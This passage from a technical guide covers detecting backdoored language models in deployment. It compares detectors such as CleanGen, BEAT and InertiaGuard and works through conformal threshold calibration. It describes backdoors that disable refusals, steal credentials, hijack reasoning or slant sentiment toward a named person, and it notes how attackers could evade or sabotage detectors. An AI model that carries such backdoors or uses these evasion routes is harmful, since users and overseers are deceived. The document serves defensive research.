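BEAT covers only backdoors that switch off refusals. If a trigger makes the model recommend a malicious website but leaves its refusals intact, the model's answer to the probe should stay the same. Yi and colleagues argue that other backdoors are less serious because they affect at most the person who triggers them, and the paper assumes that person is the attacker. That argument is hard to accept for agents, because in *SilentCall* an ordinary date triggers the backdoor and the user loses their credentials.

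BEAT needs only text, so it works through any API. But the company would have to send 10,000 copies of a plainly harmful request every day, so it should ask the provider for permission first.

### CleanGen: comparing the model with a second one

CleanGen compares the suspect model with a reference model as the suspect writes. If the suspect is much more confident about a token than the reference is, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference. For each token, it computes

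s = P(token in the suspect model) / P(token in the reference model)

and replaces the token if s is at least 20. If the suspect gives "Download" a probability of 0.98 and the reference gives it 0.02, the ratio is 49 and CleanGen replaces it. If the reference gives it 0.20, the ratio is 4.9 and the word stays. To save time, the suspect writes four tokens before the reference checks them all at once, and if one fails, writing resumes from that point.

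The user needs token probabilities from the suspect and reference models and a way to make the suspect continue from a replaced token. Downloaded weights allow this, but a chat API may not. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens. The reference can be weaker than the suspect, and it can have a backdoor as long as a different attacker planted it. Li and colleagues made their references by fine-tuning public models on 2,000 examples. When they used references with a different attacker's backdoor, attacks on the suspect succeeded at most 5% of the time.

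CleanGen was tested on five backdoors with different kinds of output. It reduced the success rate from 35% to 2% for a backdoor that steered the sentiment of answers, and from 20% to 0 for one that favoured a particular brand. It also stopped a backdoor that inserted a line of code. For two backdoors that produced harmful chat answers, the success rate fell from 65% to 2% and from 77% to 3%. Scores on a test of helpfulness barely changed, and generating text took about 1.3 times as long on average.

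*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a more recent paper, supports these results. In its tests, CleanGen used a clean reference model fine-tuned for the task and reduced the attack's success rate to zero in three settings. The paper limits this conclusion to users who have such a reference model and can see token probabilities.

CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens without raising an alarm, so the company would not learn that someone had attacked it. Counting the replacements doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. Li and colleagues found that CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on clean inputs and usually more on triggered ones. But it replaced fewer on triggered inputs than on clean ones for the code backdoor, where the malicious line was only a small part of each program.

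Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector by flagging an input when CleanGen's changes greatly altered the meaning of the answer. On the Llama model, this caught an average of 71% of triggered inputs in conversation, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. On CommonsenseQA, it caught 80% but also flagged 54% of clean inputs. They suspect that the tested model and CleanGen's reference model differed too much in size and training. A company whose model has learned specialised vocabulary might have the same problem, since a general reference model would assign those words low probabilities.

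### InertiaGuard: finding a hijacked chain of thought

Some models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. A backdoor can let this reasoning start correctly and then redirect it. For example, a model shown a picture with a particular logo might work out that option B is correct, write "Wait, let me think", and settle on option C. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* that genuine self-correction can look the same. Their detector, InertiaGuard, tests whether the model changed its answer too easily.

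At the end of each sentence, InertiaGuard adds "Therefore, the final answer is" and reads the model's probability for each option. It then compares two points in the reasoning, i and j:

belief inertia = H − B

H is the total entropy of the model's next-token predictions between points i and j, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write. B is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities at j and at i, and is large when the model has switched answers. A switch that comes from ordinary reasoning usually involves a lot of uncertainty, but a backdoored model has learned the switch from its poisoned examples and writes it with little uncertainty.

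Suppose the probability of option B falls from 0.98 to 0.02 while that of option C rises from 0.02 to 0.98. The divergence is 0.96 × ln 49, or about 3.7. If the model wrote 12 tokens between the two measurements, with an entropy of 0.6 each, H is 7.2 and the belief inertia is 7.2 − 3.7 = 3.5. If each token had an entropy of only 0.05, H is 0.6 and the belief inertia is 0.6 − 3.7 = −3.1, which is very suspicious.

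In theory, belief inertia should never be negative if the model always chooses the most likely token and its answer probabilities are consistent over time. With H at 0.6, the model must have had at least a 55% chance of writing those 12 tokens. After writing them, it gave option C a probability of 0.98, so its earlier probability for C should have been at least 0.54, not 0.02. Real models are not perfectly consistent, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from 50 clean reasoning traces instead of using zero.

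Clean reasoning can also have low belief inertia, for instance when the model finishes a sum. To avoid some of these false alarms, InertiaGuard replaces the picture with a black frame and finds the tokens whose predictions change substantially. It checks only stretches of reasoning that contain such a token and bases the suspicion score on the lowest belief inertia among those stretches.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the two benchmarks whose training questions the attackers had poisoned, InertiaGuard's average AUROC was 0.993, and it caught 97% of hijacked answers at a target false-positive rate of 5%. On two other benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.979 and the detection rate 90%. The best alternative, which used a second model to examine the picture and judge the reasoning, caught about 91% of hijacked answers on the first pair of benchmarks but only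 35% on the second.

Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the options, InertiaGuard still separated hijacked from clean reasoning well, but caught fewer hijacks at low false-positive rates. An attacker can also spread the change in reasoning over several small hints. This lowered the AUROC to 0.856 and the detection rate to 78%, while the attack still worked 80% of the time. Belief inertia does not require a picture, but the team did not test models that reason only about text.

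### Comparing the detectors

The detectors require different levels of access and cover different kinds of harmful output. Wang and colleagues timed both ONION and ConfGuard, but the other delays in the table come from separate experiments.

| Detector | Access needed | Delay added | Harmful output covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Text; a small language model | 5.5 s on a 5.4 s answer | Any, if the trigger is an out-of-place word |
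| ConfGuard | Probability of the likeliest token | 0.02 s on a 5.4 s answer | A fixed text of more than ten tokens |
| BEAT | Text; a small embedding model | About 0.9 s per input | Answers to requests the model should refuse |
| CleanGen | Token probabilities; control over the next token; a reference model | About 30% of writing time | Words the reference finds very unlikely |
| InertiaGuard | All token probabilities; ability to rerun partial answers and change the picture | 0.8 s on a 4.9 s answer | A changed answer in reasoning about a picture |

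ConfGuard and BEAT complement each other, and the company could run both on a downloaded model, adding about a second per question. Together they would still miss a backdoor that only slants the model's tone about one person or company. Hughes and colleagues built such models, in which a famous person is the trigger and the answer stays on topic but turns negative.

A famous name fits naturally into a question, so ONION is unlikely to remove it. The criticism can be different each time, so ConfGuard has no fixed text to detect. The model still refuses harmful requests, so BEAT has no change in refusals to measure. InertiaGuard detects changes of answer, and a slanted description may not involve one. The activation-based scores in the previous section do not depend on the output, but a name that also appears in many clean inputs may not produce unusual activations.

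CleanGen has the best chance, as its results on sentiment and brands show, but a subtle slant could escape it. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a word can reach a ratio of 20 only if its probability under the reference model is 0.05 or less. Suppose that, in a description of a chief executive, the reference gives "ambitious" a probability of 0.40 and "erratic" 0.06. Even if the backdoored model is certain to write "erratic", the ratio is only about 17 and the word stays. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch this word, and doing so hardly affected helpfulness in Li and colleagues' tests. But ten word choices with a ratio of 3 each would still pass, even though the suspect model is nearly 60,000 times as likely as the reference to make all ten.

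The company could multiply the ratios over a whole answer, but small differences between the models unrelated to any backdoor would add up too. A negative answer may also be fair, and a reference model trained on different news coverage may describe the executive more favorably. The company would be more likely to notice a slant if it asked the same questions about many comparable people and looked for one whom the model consistently describes more negatively.

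## Setting the alarm threshold from clean inputs

To use any of these detectors, the company has to choose a threshold, and its clean inputs are enough to limit false alarms. The procedure is the same for every detector:

1. Collect clean inputs from the same source as the inputs the detector will face, and process them in the same way, with the same prompts, temperature and length of answer.
2. Use one part of them to fit whatever the detector has to learn, such as the mean and covariance for a Mahalanobis distance.
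3. Score the rest, which form the calibration set, and sort the scores.
4. Choose a target false-positive rate and work out how many calibration scores may lie above the threshold.
5. Set the threshold at the next score down, and raise an alarm only for inputs that score strictly higher.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Suppose the company accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, or 500 false alarms a day, and uses a detector that, like BEAT, is not trained on clean inputs. The company can then put all 1,000 of its clean inputs into the calibration set.

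### The split-conformal threshold

The company should put the threshold at the 50th-highest of the 1,000 calibration scores, which leaves 49 above it. A new clean input brings the total to 1,001 scores, and its score can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. With 50 calibration scores above the threshold, the chance could be as high as 51/1,001, or just over 5%.

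For n calibration scores and a target rate α, the rank of the threshold, counting from the lowest score, is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the split-conformal threshold. If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the target, and *IDEA* sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector never raises an alarm. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean inputs, in which case the threshold is the highest score.

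The argument requires no assumptions about the detector or the distribution of its scores. The guarantee holds even for a detector that assigns random scores, so it is not evidence that a detector can catch anything.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on calibration inputs and new inputs being alike. *IDEA*, which presents a detector for agents that operate a screen, describes a test using screenshots collected without the resizing used in training. The agent's success rate on clean steps fell to 60%, but the detector still flagged only 8 of 800 clean steps at a 1% target, because the calibration screenshots had the same fault. The guarantee would not have applied if the new screenshots alone had been the wrong size. Inputs that change over time cause the same problem.

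### From an average to the company's own threshold

The split-conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The company draws one set and uses it for every input. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and false alarms will be too frequent until someone replaces the set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a guarantee averaged over many possible data sets may not satisfy a company that has only one.

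With 99 clean inputs and a 1% target, the alarm threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. The true false-positive rate exceeds 1% whenever none of those scores falls in the top 1% of the clean distribution, which has a probability of about 37% (0.99⁹⁹). The rate still averages 1% over all calibration sets, because it is lower than 1% in the other 63%.

A conditional guarantee holds for the company's own calibration set with a probability that the company chooses, such as 95%. The same reasoning provides one. If j calibration scores lie above the threshold, the true rate exceeds α only when at most j of the n scores fall in the top α of the clean distribution. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For a failure probability of δ, the company should choose the largest j for which

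P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ j) ≤ δ

For a target false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the calibration set needs at least 299 clean inputs, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The threshold is again the highest score in the set. A company that receives 10,000 inputs a day and can investigate only ten alarms needs a target of 0.1%. That takes 999 clean inputs for the marginal guarantee and 2,995 for the conditional guarantee at 95% confidence.

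In the running example, the exact rule allows 38 scores above the threshold, which leaves about a 4% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%. With 39 scores, that chance would be about 6%.

Bates and colleagues cite an earlier result that if j of n clean scores lie above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(j + 1, n − j) distribution. The relative spread of this distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), where α is the target rate, so a low target needs many more clean inputs than a high one for the same relative precision. Even with 1,600 clean inputs, a split-conformal threshold with a 1% target has about a 3% chance of producing a true rate above 1.5%.

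The conditional guarantee requires the calibration inputs to be independent, not just exchangeable. A thousand messages from 50 customers contain less information than a thousand from a thousand different customers, so the binomial calculation would overstate how confident the company can be.

### The guarantee of Xian and colleagues

Xian and colleagues, whose Mahalanobis score an earlier section described, also prove a conditional guarantee. They choose the threshold λ so that the share of calibration scores at or below it is

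F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The square root is a safety margin. If the calibration inputs and new clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the scores are continuous, the true false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem applies only when α is larger than the margin, since otherwise the formula requires more than 100% of the scores. With 1,000 clean inputs, the default in the paper's experiments, and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the theorem does not cover target false-positive rates below 4.3%.

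To meet the company's 5% target, the threshold must have at least 99.3% of the scores at or below it, so at most seven can be above it. The table compares the three rules. Its last column assumes that clean and triggered scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and that triggered scores average three standard deviations higher.

| Rule, with 1,000 clean inputs and a 5% target | Scores allowed above the threshold | Average false alarms a day | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Triggered inputs caught |
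|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-conformal | 49 | 500 | 48% | 91% |
| Exact binomial, 95% confidence | 38 | 390 | 4% | 89% |
| Xian and colleagues, 95% confidence | 7 | 80 | Practically zero | 72% |

In this example, moving from the marginal guarantee to the exact conditional one lowers detection by two percentage points. Xian and colleagues' formula lowers it by 19 and provides far more protection against false alarms than the company asked for. If the company wanted to limit false alarms to 80 a day, it could choose a lower target and use the exact rule.

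The gap is even wider for a 1% target.

| Rule | Clean inputs needed for a 1% target | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Split-conformal | 99 | On average over calibration sets |
| Exact binomial | 299 | For the user's own set, with 95% confidence |
| Xian and colleagues | 18,445 | For the user's own set, with 95% confidence |

With 18,445 clean inputs, the paper's formula sets the threshold at the highest score, where the false-alarm rate averages about one in 18,000. The paper's algorithm also uses the highest clean score when a user has fewer inputs than the theorem needs. This fallback is safer than the theorem suggests, since the binomial calculation shows that 299 clean inputs are enough to keep the false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

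The formula is so strict because it relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error at every threshold at once with the same margin. That margin suits the middle of the distribution, but errors near the top are much smaller. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an estimate from 1,000 inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

A bound that covers every threshold is useful if the company wants to try several and keep the one it likes best. The exact rule requires the company to fix its target before it looks at the scores, so the 95% no longer applies after such a search. Bates and colleagues derive bounds that allow the search and, for high scores, add much less to the apparent rate than the inequality does. With 1,000 inputs and 90% confidence, one of their bounds raises an apparent rate of 2.5% to 3.8%, while the inequality raises it to 6.4%.

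### Conformal p-values

An alarm only says that a score passed the threshold. A conformal p-value also shows by how much, on a scale that means the same for every detector:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

If three of the company's 1,000 calibration scores are at least as high as a new input's score, the input's p-value is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.4%. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is 5% or less is equivalent to the split-conformal rule. The probability that an input is clean also depends on how common triggers are, so it is not the same as the p-value.

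With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001, however strange the input. This matters if the company wants to limit the share of its alarms that are false, instead of the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which evaluates a batch of p-values together. Bates and colleagues prove that it works with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. To keep the expected share of false alarms at or below 10% in a batch of 10,000 inputs, the procedure flags r inputs only if each has a p-value of at most 0.1 × r/10,000. Since the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, it must flag at least 100 inputs or none. On a day with five triggered inputs, it would probably flag none. To be able to flag just five, the company would need about 20,000 calibration inputs.

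The company might also combine a day's p-values to check whether the day as a whole looks unusual. Fisher's method, a common way to do this, fails here because it assumes the p-values are independent. They all depend on the same calibration set, so if its scores happen to be low, every p-value that day will tend to be too low. Bates and colleagues provide a correction, along with a formula for the effect in large samples. By that formula, with ten new inputs for every calibration input, an uncorrected test meant to give a false alarm on 5% of clean days would give one on about 31%.

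### Keeping fitting and calibration apart

Every rule so far assumes that the detector treats calibration inputs and new clean inputs alike. That assumption fails if the company uses the same inputs to fit a mean and covariance and to set the threshold. The fit adapts to those inputs, so they score as less anomalous than new clean inputs, and the threshold ends up too low.

Suppose a layer has 512 normally distributed activations and the company estimates their mean and covariance from all 1,000 clean inputs, without shrinkage. The squared Mahalanobis distances of those inputs average about 512, and only 5% exceed about 550. For new clean inputs, the squared distances average about 1,050, so a threshold of 550 would raise an alarm on nearly every one.

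When a layer has more activations than there are inputs used for fitting, those inputs are all exactly the same distance from the mean, so their scores are useless for calibration. *IDEA* set this threshold on other inputs because its agent has 2,048 activations at the relevant layer, more than the number of inputs used for fitting.

Shrinkage reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the 512 activations have equal variances and the company uses Xian and colleagues' shrinkage level of 0.5, the fitted inputs score about 450 on average and new clean inputs about 580. Almost all new clean inputs would still exceed a threshold set on the fitted ones.

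The algorithm that Xian and colleagues published computes the mean and covariance from the whole clean set, then sets the threshold from the scores of those same inputs. They split the set only to choose the shrinkage level. Their theorem assumes that the scores of the clean set and of new inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Fitting the detector to the clean set breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their own detector.

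They acknowledge that an unstable covariance estimate can affect the false-positive rate, and they chose the shrinkage level partly to prevent this. In their experiments, the rate averaged close to the target over ten runs. Real activations probably vary mainly in a few directions, which would leave much less room for overfitting than in the example with equal variances. But an average over ten runs doesn't show how often a single calibration set fails.

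Splitting the data makes the guarantee hold. If the company fits the detector on 500 inputs and calibrates it on the other 500, the exact rule allows 16 scores above the threshold for a 5% target. The average false-positive rate drops from 3.9% to 3.4%, so the threshold is only slightly more conservative.

Any choice that depends on the clean inputs counts as fitting. IBD-PSC, for example, uses about 100 clean images to choose how many layers to amplify, so its threshold should be set on different images. *IDEA* involves several such choices, so it divides the clean data into one part for fitting the covariance, another for the detector's intermediate settings and a third for the final threshold. It also keeps all screens from the same app in one part, since two of them can be nearly identical. The company could likewise keep all messages from the same customer in one part.

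### Tied scores

Some detectors produce only a few different scores. SCALE-UP, for example, produces six. Suppose 60 of the company's 1,000 clean photographs keep their label in all five brightened copies and get the highest score, 1. The 50th-highest score, which sets the threshold, is then also 1. No input can score above 1, so the detector never raises an alarm.

SCALE-UP failed this way in *IDEA*'s tests, as did a second detector that counts agreements. Both had false-positive and detection rates of zero. The guarantee still held, because it sets only an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

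Raising an alarm for scores equal to the threshold would not solve the problem, because in the example it would flag about 6% of clean photographs instead of the target 5%. The company could instead break the ties by adding a tiny random number to every score. Zhang and colleagues, who developed InertiaGuard, did this for a rival detector that uses a language model to rate suspicion from 0 to 100, because the model gave 8% to 16% of clean reasoning traces a score of 90 or more.

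Random tie-breaking brings the false-positive rate up to its target, but chance then decides which tied inputs raise an alarm. About five in six photographs with a score of 1 would raise one, whether or not they contain a trigger, so an attacker who can send the same photograph several times would eventually get it through. A better tie-breaker is a finer measurement, such as the average probability that the model assigns to the original label across the five copies.

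### Fixed constants and other informal rules

Many published detectors use a simpler rule, a fixed threshold. IBD-PSC raises an alarm when its score is above 0.9, TeCo's tests used a threshold of 1, and ConfGuard allows at most ten highly confident tokens in a row. These thresholds can be set without clean inputs, but their false-positive rates can change with the model or the data. ConfGuard's rate varied widely across both.

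Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, measured a similar change when they used SCALE-UP to search training data for poisoned images. On handwritten digits, it flagged 17.5% of clean images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 56.8% when it was ten times as large and 84.3% when it was a hundred times as large. They attribute this to signals that depend on the whole distribution, including global thresholds. Their own detector, which looks for images whose predictions barely change when noise is added, uses a split-conformal threshold instead.

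For some scores, no single threshold could work for every task. The score that Niu and colleagues use in BDetCLIP is a sum over all the classes in a task, so its scale depends on the number of classes, and a threshold that suits 1,000 classes is unlikely to suit ten.

For users with no clean traces, Zhang and colleagues suggest that InertiaGuard raise an alarm when belief inertia falls below −1. This fixed threshold has some theoretical support, because belief inertia should never be negative in an ideally consistent model, and −1 allows for some inconsistency. But the theory justifies it only if the inconsistency is no larger than 1, which a user would have to take on trust.

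Another common rule is to set the threshold at the most extreme clean score, as Khilar did with held-out clean models. This is a split-conformal threshold with an average false-positive rate of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean examples in the calibration set. The rate is 9% with ten examples and 0.1% with 1,000.

Using the highest score as the threshold is also risky because the company believes, but does not know, that all 1,000 calibration inputs are clean. If one of them contains the trigger and scores above all the others, its score becomes the threshold, and about half of future triggered inputs will fall below it. The exact rule is much less sensitive to such an input, which would take up only one of the 38 places above the threshold.

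It can still fail if the trigger is common, such as a politician's name. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 calibration inputs contain the name, and all 60 score higher than every clean input. The threshold then falls among the triggered scores, and the detector catches only about 64% of triggered inputs. The highest-score rule would catch fewer than 2%. The company can check for this problem by reading the highest-scoring calibration inputs before it sets the threshold.

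### How few clean inputs are enough?

Zhang and colleagues set InertiaGuard's threshold at the 95% quantile of 50 clean traces, without the correction for the new input. By the usual definition, this is the 48th-lowest score, which a new clean trace exceeds 5.9% of the time on average (3/51). The split-conformal rule would use the 49th-lowest score, for an average of 3.9%. This difference is small compared with the variation between calibration sets. With the plain quantile, about one in nine sets of 50 traces would produce a true false-positive rate above 10%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, a user needs at least 59 clean inputs.

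They also tested calibration sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 traces, each on the same 100 test items. InertiaGuard's detection rate stayed high with a few dozen traces and did not rise steadily as the sets grew. They take this as support for using small calibration sets.

However, the results for this test include only detection rates. A calibration set with unusually low scores produces a low threshold, which catches more hijacked answers but also flags more clean ones, so a high detection rate does not rule out a threshold that is too low. In a separate test of different temperatures, with 50 traces for each, the measured false-positive rate stayed near 5%. That is reassuring about the average, but a user who calibrates once could still be among the one in nine whose threshold is too low.

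### What a stricter threshold costs

A lower false-alarm target lets more triggers through. *IDEA* caught an average of 97.2% of triggered steps across five kinds of backdoor at a 1% target, but 84.4% at a 0.5% target.

The loss varied widely between backdoors. Detection stayed at 97.6% or higher for three backdoors with conspicuous triggers. It fell from 96.2% to 70.2% for one whose trigger was an icon that could appear anywhere on the screen, and from 89.8% to 56.9% for another whose trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole screen. A user who does not know the trigger cannot tell how large a loss to expect.

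Part of the drop in detection came from having too few clean inputs. *IDEA* set its final threshold using between 246 and 359 of them, and it gives a real score only to the 5% or so that look unusual in a preliminary check. At the 0.5% false-alarm target, the threshold therefore depended on one or two scores. Using fewer inputs caused the same problem at the 1% target, where detection of the faint pattern fell from 88.3% with 400 clean calibration inputs to 71.5% with 200.

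Running two detectors makes the shortage worse. If the company uses both ConfGuard and BEAT and wants at most 5% of clean inputs to set off either, the simplest solution is to give each a target of 2.5%. Each threshold is then stricter than it would be alone, so the second detector has to catch enough additional triggers to make up for those the stricter thresholds miss. *IDEA* tested a similar combination of two scores, and on the two hardest backdoors it caught fewer triggered steps than the paper's single score. *IDEA* could not use the combination at an overall target of 0.5%, because each score would have needed at least 399 calibration inputs.

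The company could limit missed triggers by the same method if it had a calibration set of triggered inputs. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) does this for pairs of images and captions. Its method first picks out pairs that are probably poisoned and uses them as the calibration set. A low conformal p-value then means that a new pair would be unusual if it were poisoned, so the method clears only pairs with low values. This bounds the chance of clearing a poisoned pair, provided the new pair is exchangeable with the suspected ones. The company can't build such a set because it has no triggered inputs.

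## Running the detector on daily inputs

The company sets its detector to a target false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose one of each day's 10,000 inputs contains a trigger, and the detector catches 97% of triggered inputs, which is about the average *IDEA* reports at that target. On average, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and 0.97 real ones a day, so just under 1% of its alarms are real.

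The share of alarms that are real is called the precision. If π is the share of inputs that contain a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching every trigger would raise precision only from 0.96% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9% if the detection rate stayed at 97%, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer triggers. Precision also depends on how many triggered inputs the attacker sends. At the current false-positive rate, about half of the alarms would be real on a day with 100 triggered inputs.

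Reviewing 100 alarms at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. A reviewer who has found nothing in the last 2,000 alarms may not read the next one carefully.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the company adds another detector with the same error rates and reviews only the inputs that both flag. If the two erred independently, one false alarm a day would remain, and the pair would catch 94% of triggered inputs. Nearly half of the alarms would then be real.

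False alarms are rarely independent, because an unusual clean input can trigger many detectors. In one of *IDEA*'s tests, a plain Mahalanobis detector flagged 30 of the 33 clean steps furthest from the clean average. *IDEA* flagged five of the same 33, or 15%, although it flagged fewer than 1% of clean steps overall. Some of this overlap is by design, because *IDEA* examines only steps that a looser Mahalanobis check has flagged as unusual. If the company's second detector flagged 15% of the first one's false alarms, 15 false alarms would remain each day, and only about 6% of alarms would be real.

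The company can limit these joint false alarms without knowing the overlap. It converts each detector's score into a rank among some spare clean inputs, takes the less suspicious of the two ranks as a combined score, and sets one split-conformal threshold on that score. The company has no such protection against missed triggers, because the pair misses every trigger that either detector misses. Keenan and colleagues suggest using functional attribution to confirm alarms from a detector that takes little compute, but they leave it to future work to measure how independent the two are.

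A check is more likely to be independent if it tests for something different. For example, a monitor that checks whether a command is harmful is not particularly likely to flag a harmless command just because the request was oddly worded.

### When the inputs change

New customers, new languages and new software versions can break the exchangeability that the false-alarm guarantee depends on. Suppose 1,000 of the daily inputs start to come from customers who write in Portuguese, a language the calibration set lacks, and 20% of their clean messages score above the threshold. The company now gets 290 false alarms a day, 200 of them from the new customers.

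*IDEA* tested clean screenshots with added noise, heavy compression, inverted colours or a harmless banner, and the false-positive rate stayed low, between 0.5% and 0.9%. However, none of these changes made the agent's internal state look more unusual, so the test gives little reassurance about changes that do.

A jump in the number of alarms is the easiest warning sign to spot. The company should compare each day's count with those of earlier days, not with the expected 100. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 1% target, an ordinary calibration set can lead to anywhere from about 50 to 170 false alarms a day, but the count should then vary by only about ten from day to day. A jump can also mean that someone has started sending triggers, so a person should read some of the new alarms before anyone changes the threshold.

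The remedy depends on what changed. If the company changed only its software, such as the instructions it adds to each message, it can run its saved clean inputs through the new version and recompute the threshold.

If the mix of inputs has changed, the company can reweight its calibration scores. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) credits this method to Tibshirani and colleagues. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 calibration inputs are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, but Portuguese now makes up 20% of traffic. Each Portuguese score then gets a weight of 4, and each English score a weight of 0.84. This works if the company knows the new proportions and the kinds of messages within each language have not changed.

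Reweighting requires a lot of data. Each Portuguese score now carries 0.4% of the total weight, and the method reserves another 0.4% for the new Portuguese message it is testing. So with a 1% target, at most one Portuguese calibration score can lie above the threshold. If the calibration set has no inputs in a language, the company has to collect new clean ones.

### Inputs that come in groups

Suppose the company's 1,000 clean inputs came from ten customers, with 100 from each. If any two messages from the same customer have a correlation of 0.1 in whether they exceed the threshold, the company's estimate of its false-positive rate is as uncertain as one based on about 92 unrelated messages (1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1)).

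*IDEA* shows a milder version of this effect. Its clean test steps came from 427 apps. For one backdoor, treating the steps as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.1% for the false-positive rate, while resampling whole apps gave 0.5% to 1.2%. The intervals from resampling apps extended above the 1% target for three of the five backdoors.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish predicting for a known group from predicting for a new one. Their methods predict the range of a future measurement, but the same reasoning applies to suspicion scores. For a known customer, the company can calibrate on that customer's inputs alone, as long as the customer still sends the same kind of messages. A customer's 100 inputs are just enough for a 1% target. But because the guarantee is only marginal, three or four of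 the ten customers would probably have a true rate above 1%.

For a new customer, the number of customers matters more than the number of inputs. Dunn and colleagues describe one valid method, which draws a single input at random from each group, in this case each customer. Ten customers then give only ten scores, which can support a false-positive rate no lower than 1/11, or about 9%.

Using all 1,000 inputs does not lower this limit. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) replaces ordinary exchangeability with a hierarchical form. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this form the groups are exchangeable with each other, as are the observations within each group. In the method it describes, each of K groups gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among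 its scores. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely high score that represents the new group. With ten customers as the groups, any target below 9.1% makes the threshold infinite, so the detector never raises an alarm. A 1% target requires 99 customers, however many inputs each has provided.

Mallick and colleagues' own method also uses the first few observations from the new group. If a new customer has sent 20 messages and the other ten have sent 100 each, the weight at infinity drops only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The early messages are more useful for adjusting the score to that customer's normal behavior. The method assumes that the number of messages a customer sends is unrelated to their content, which is doubtful if the largest customers send automated messages. An attacker who signs up as a new customer could also put triggers in those first messages.

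### A calibration set that is not clean

Recalibrating on a schedule keeps the threshold up to date, but every new calibration set may contain triggered inputs. The table shows how much a few triggered inputs can weaken the detector. It assumes a 1% target and normally distributed clean and triggered scores, with the same spread and means three standard deviations apart.

| Triggered inputs among the 1,000 | False alarms a day | Triggered inputs caught |
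|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% |
| 5 | 65 | 70% |
| 10 | 38 | 63% |
| 30 | 3 | 32% |
| 50 | Fewer than 1 | 20% |

The threshold is always the tenth-highest score, and triggered inputs push it up by taking some of the top places. This reduces false alarms, so a company that tracked only those would think its detector had improved.

Bashari and colleagues prove a general version of this. If n₀ calibration inputs are clean and n₁ are not, the false-positive rate is at most

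α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where α is the target and F is the expected share of the unclean inputs that score no higher than the threshold. With 30 triggered inputs, F is about 0.675 in the example and the bound is about 0.03%, or three false alarms a day. If the unclean inputs mostly score low, F can exceed 1 − α, and the bound rises above the target. An attacker who could fill the calibration set with unusually bland inputs might therefore cause so many false alarms that the company turns the detector off.

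Bashari and colleagues also tested contamination on six sets of images, using pictures from other collections as outliers. With a 1% target and 5% contamination, the actual false-positive rate was 0.4%, and a clean calibration set would have caught nearly twice as many outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of images without checking them raised the false-positive rate to 3.6%, because many of the deleted images were clean. Checking the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and deleting only the real outliers kept the rate at 0.8% and caught 79% more outliers than the contaminated set did.

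The company could check its own top 50, but triggers are harder to recognise than pictures from the wrong collection. A message that mentions a politician, for example, looks ordinary, so the reviewer should read the model's answer as well as the message. The reviewer should also keep every input that turns out to be clean.

Triggers can also get into the trusted inputs that a detector uses as examples of normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues tested this on one image classifier, whose trigger was a blended pattern. Their detector used functional attribution, which measures how closely an input's behaviour matches that of trusted inputs. The table gives the AUROC when some of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures.

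| Trusted pictures with the trigger | Average over all trusted pictures | Highest average for any class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

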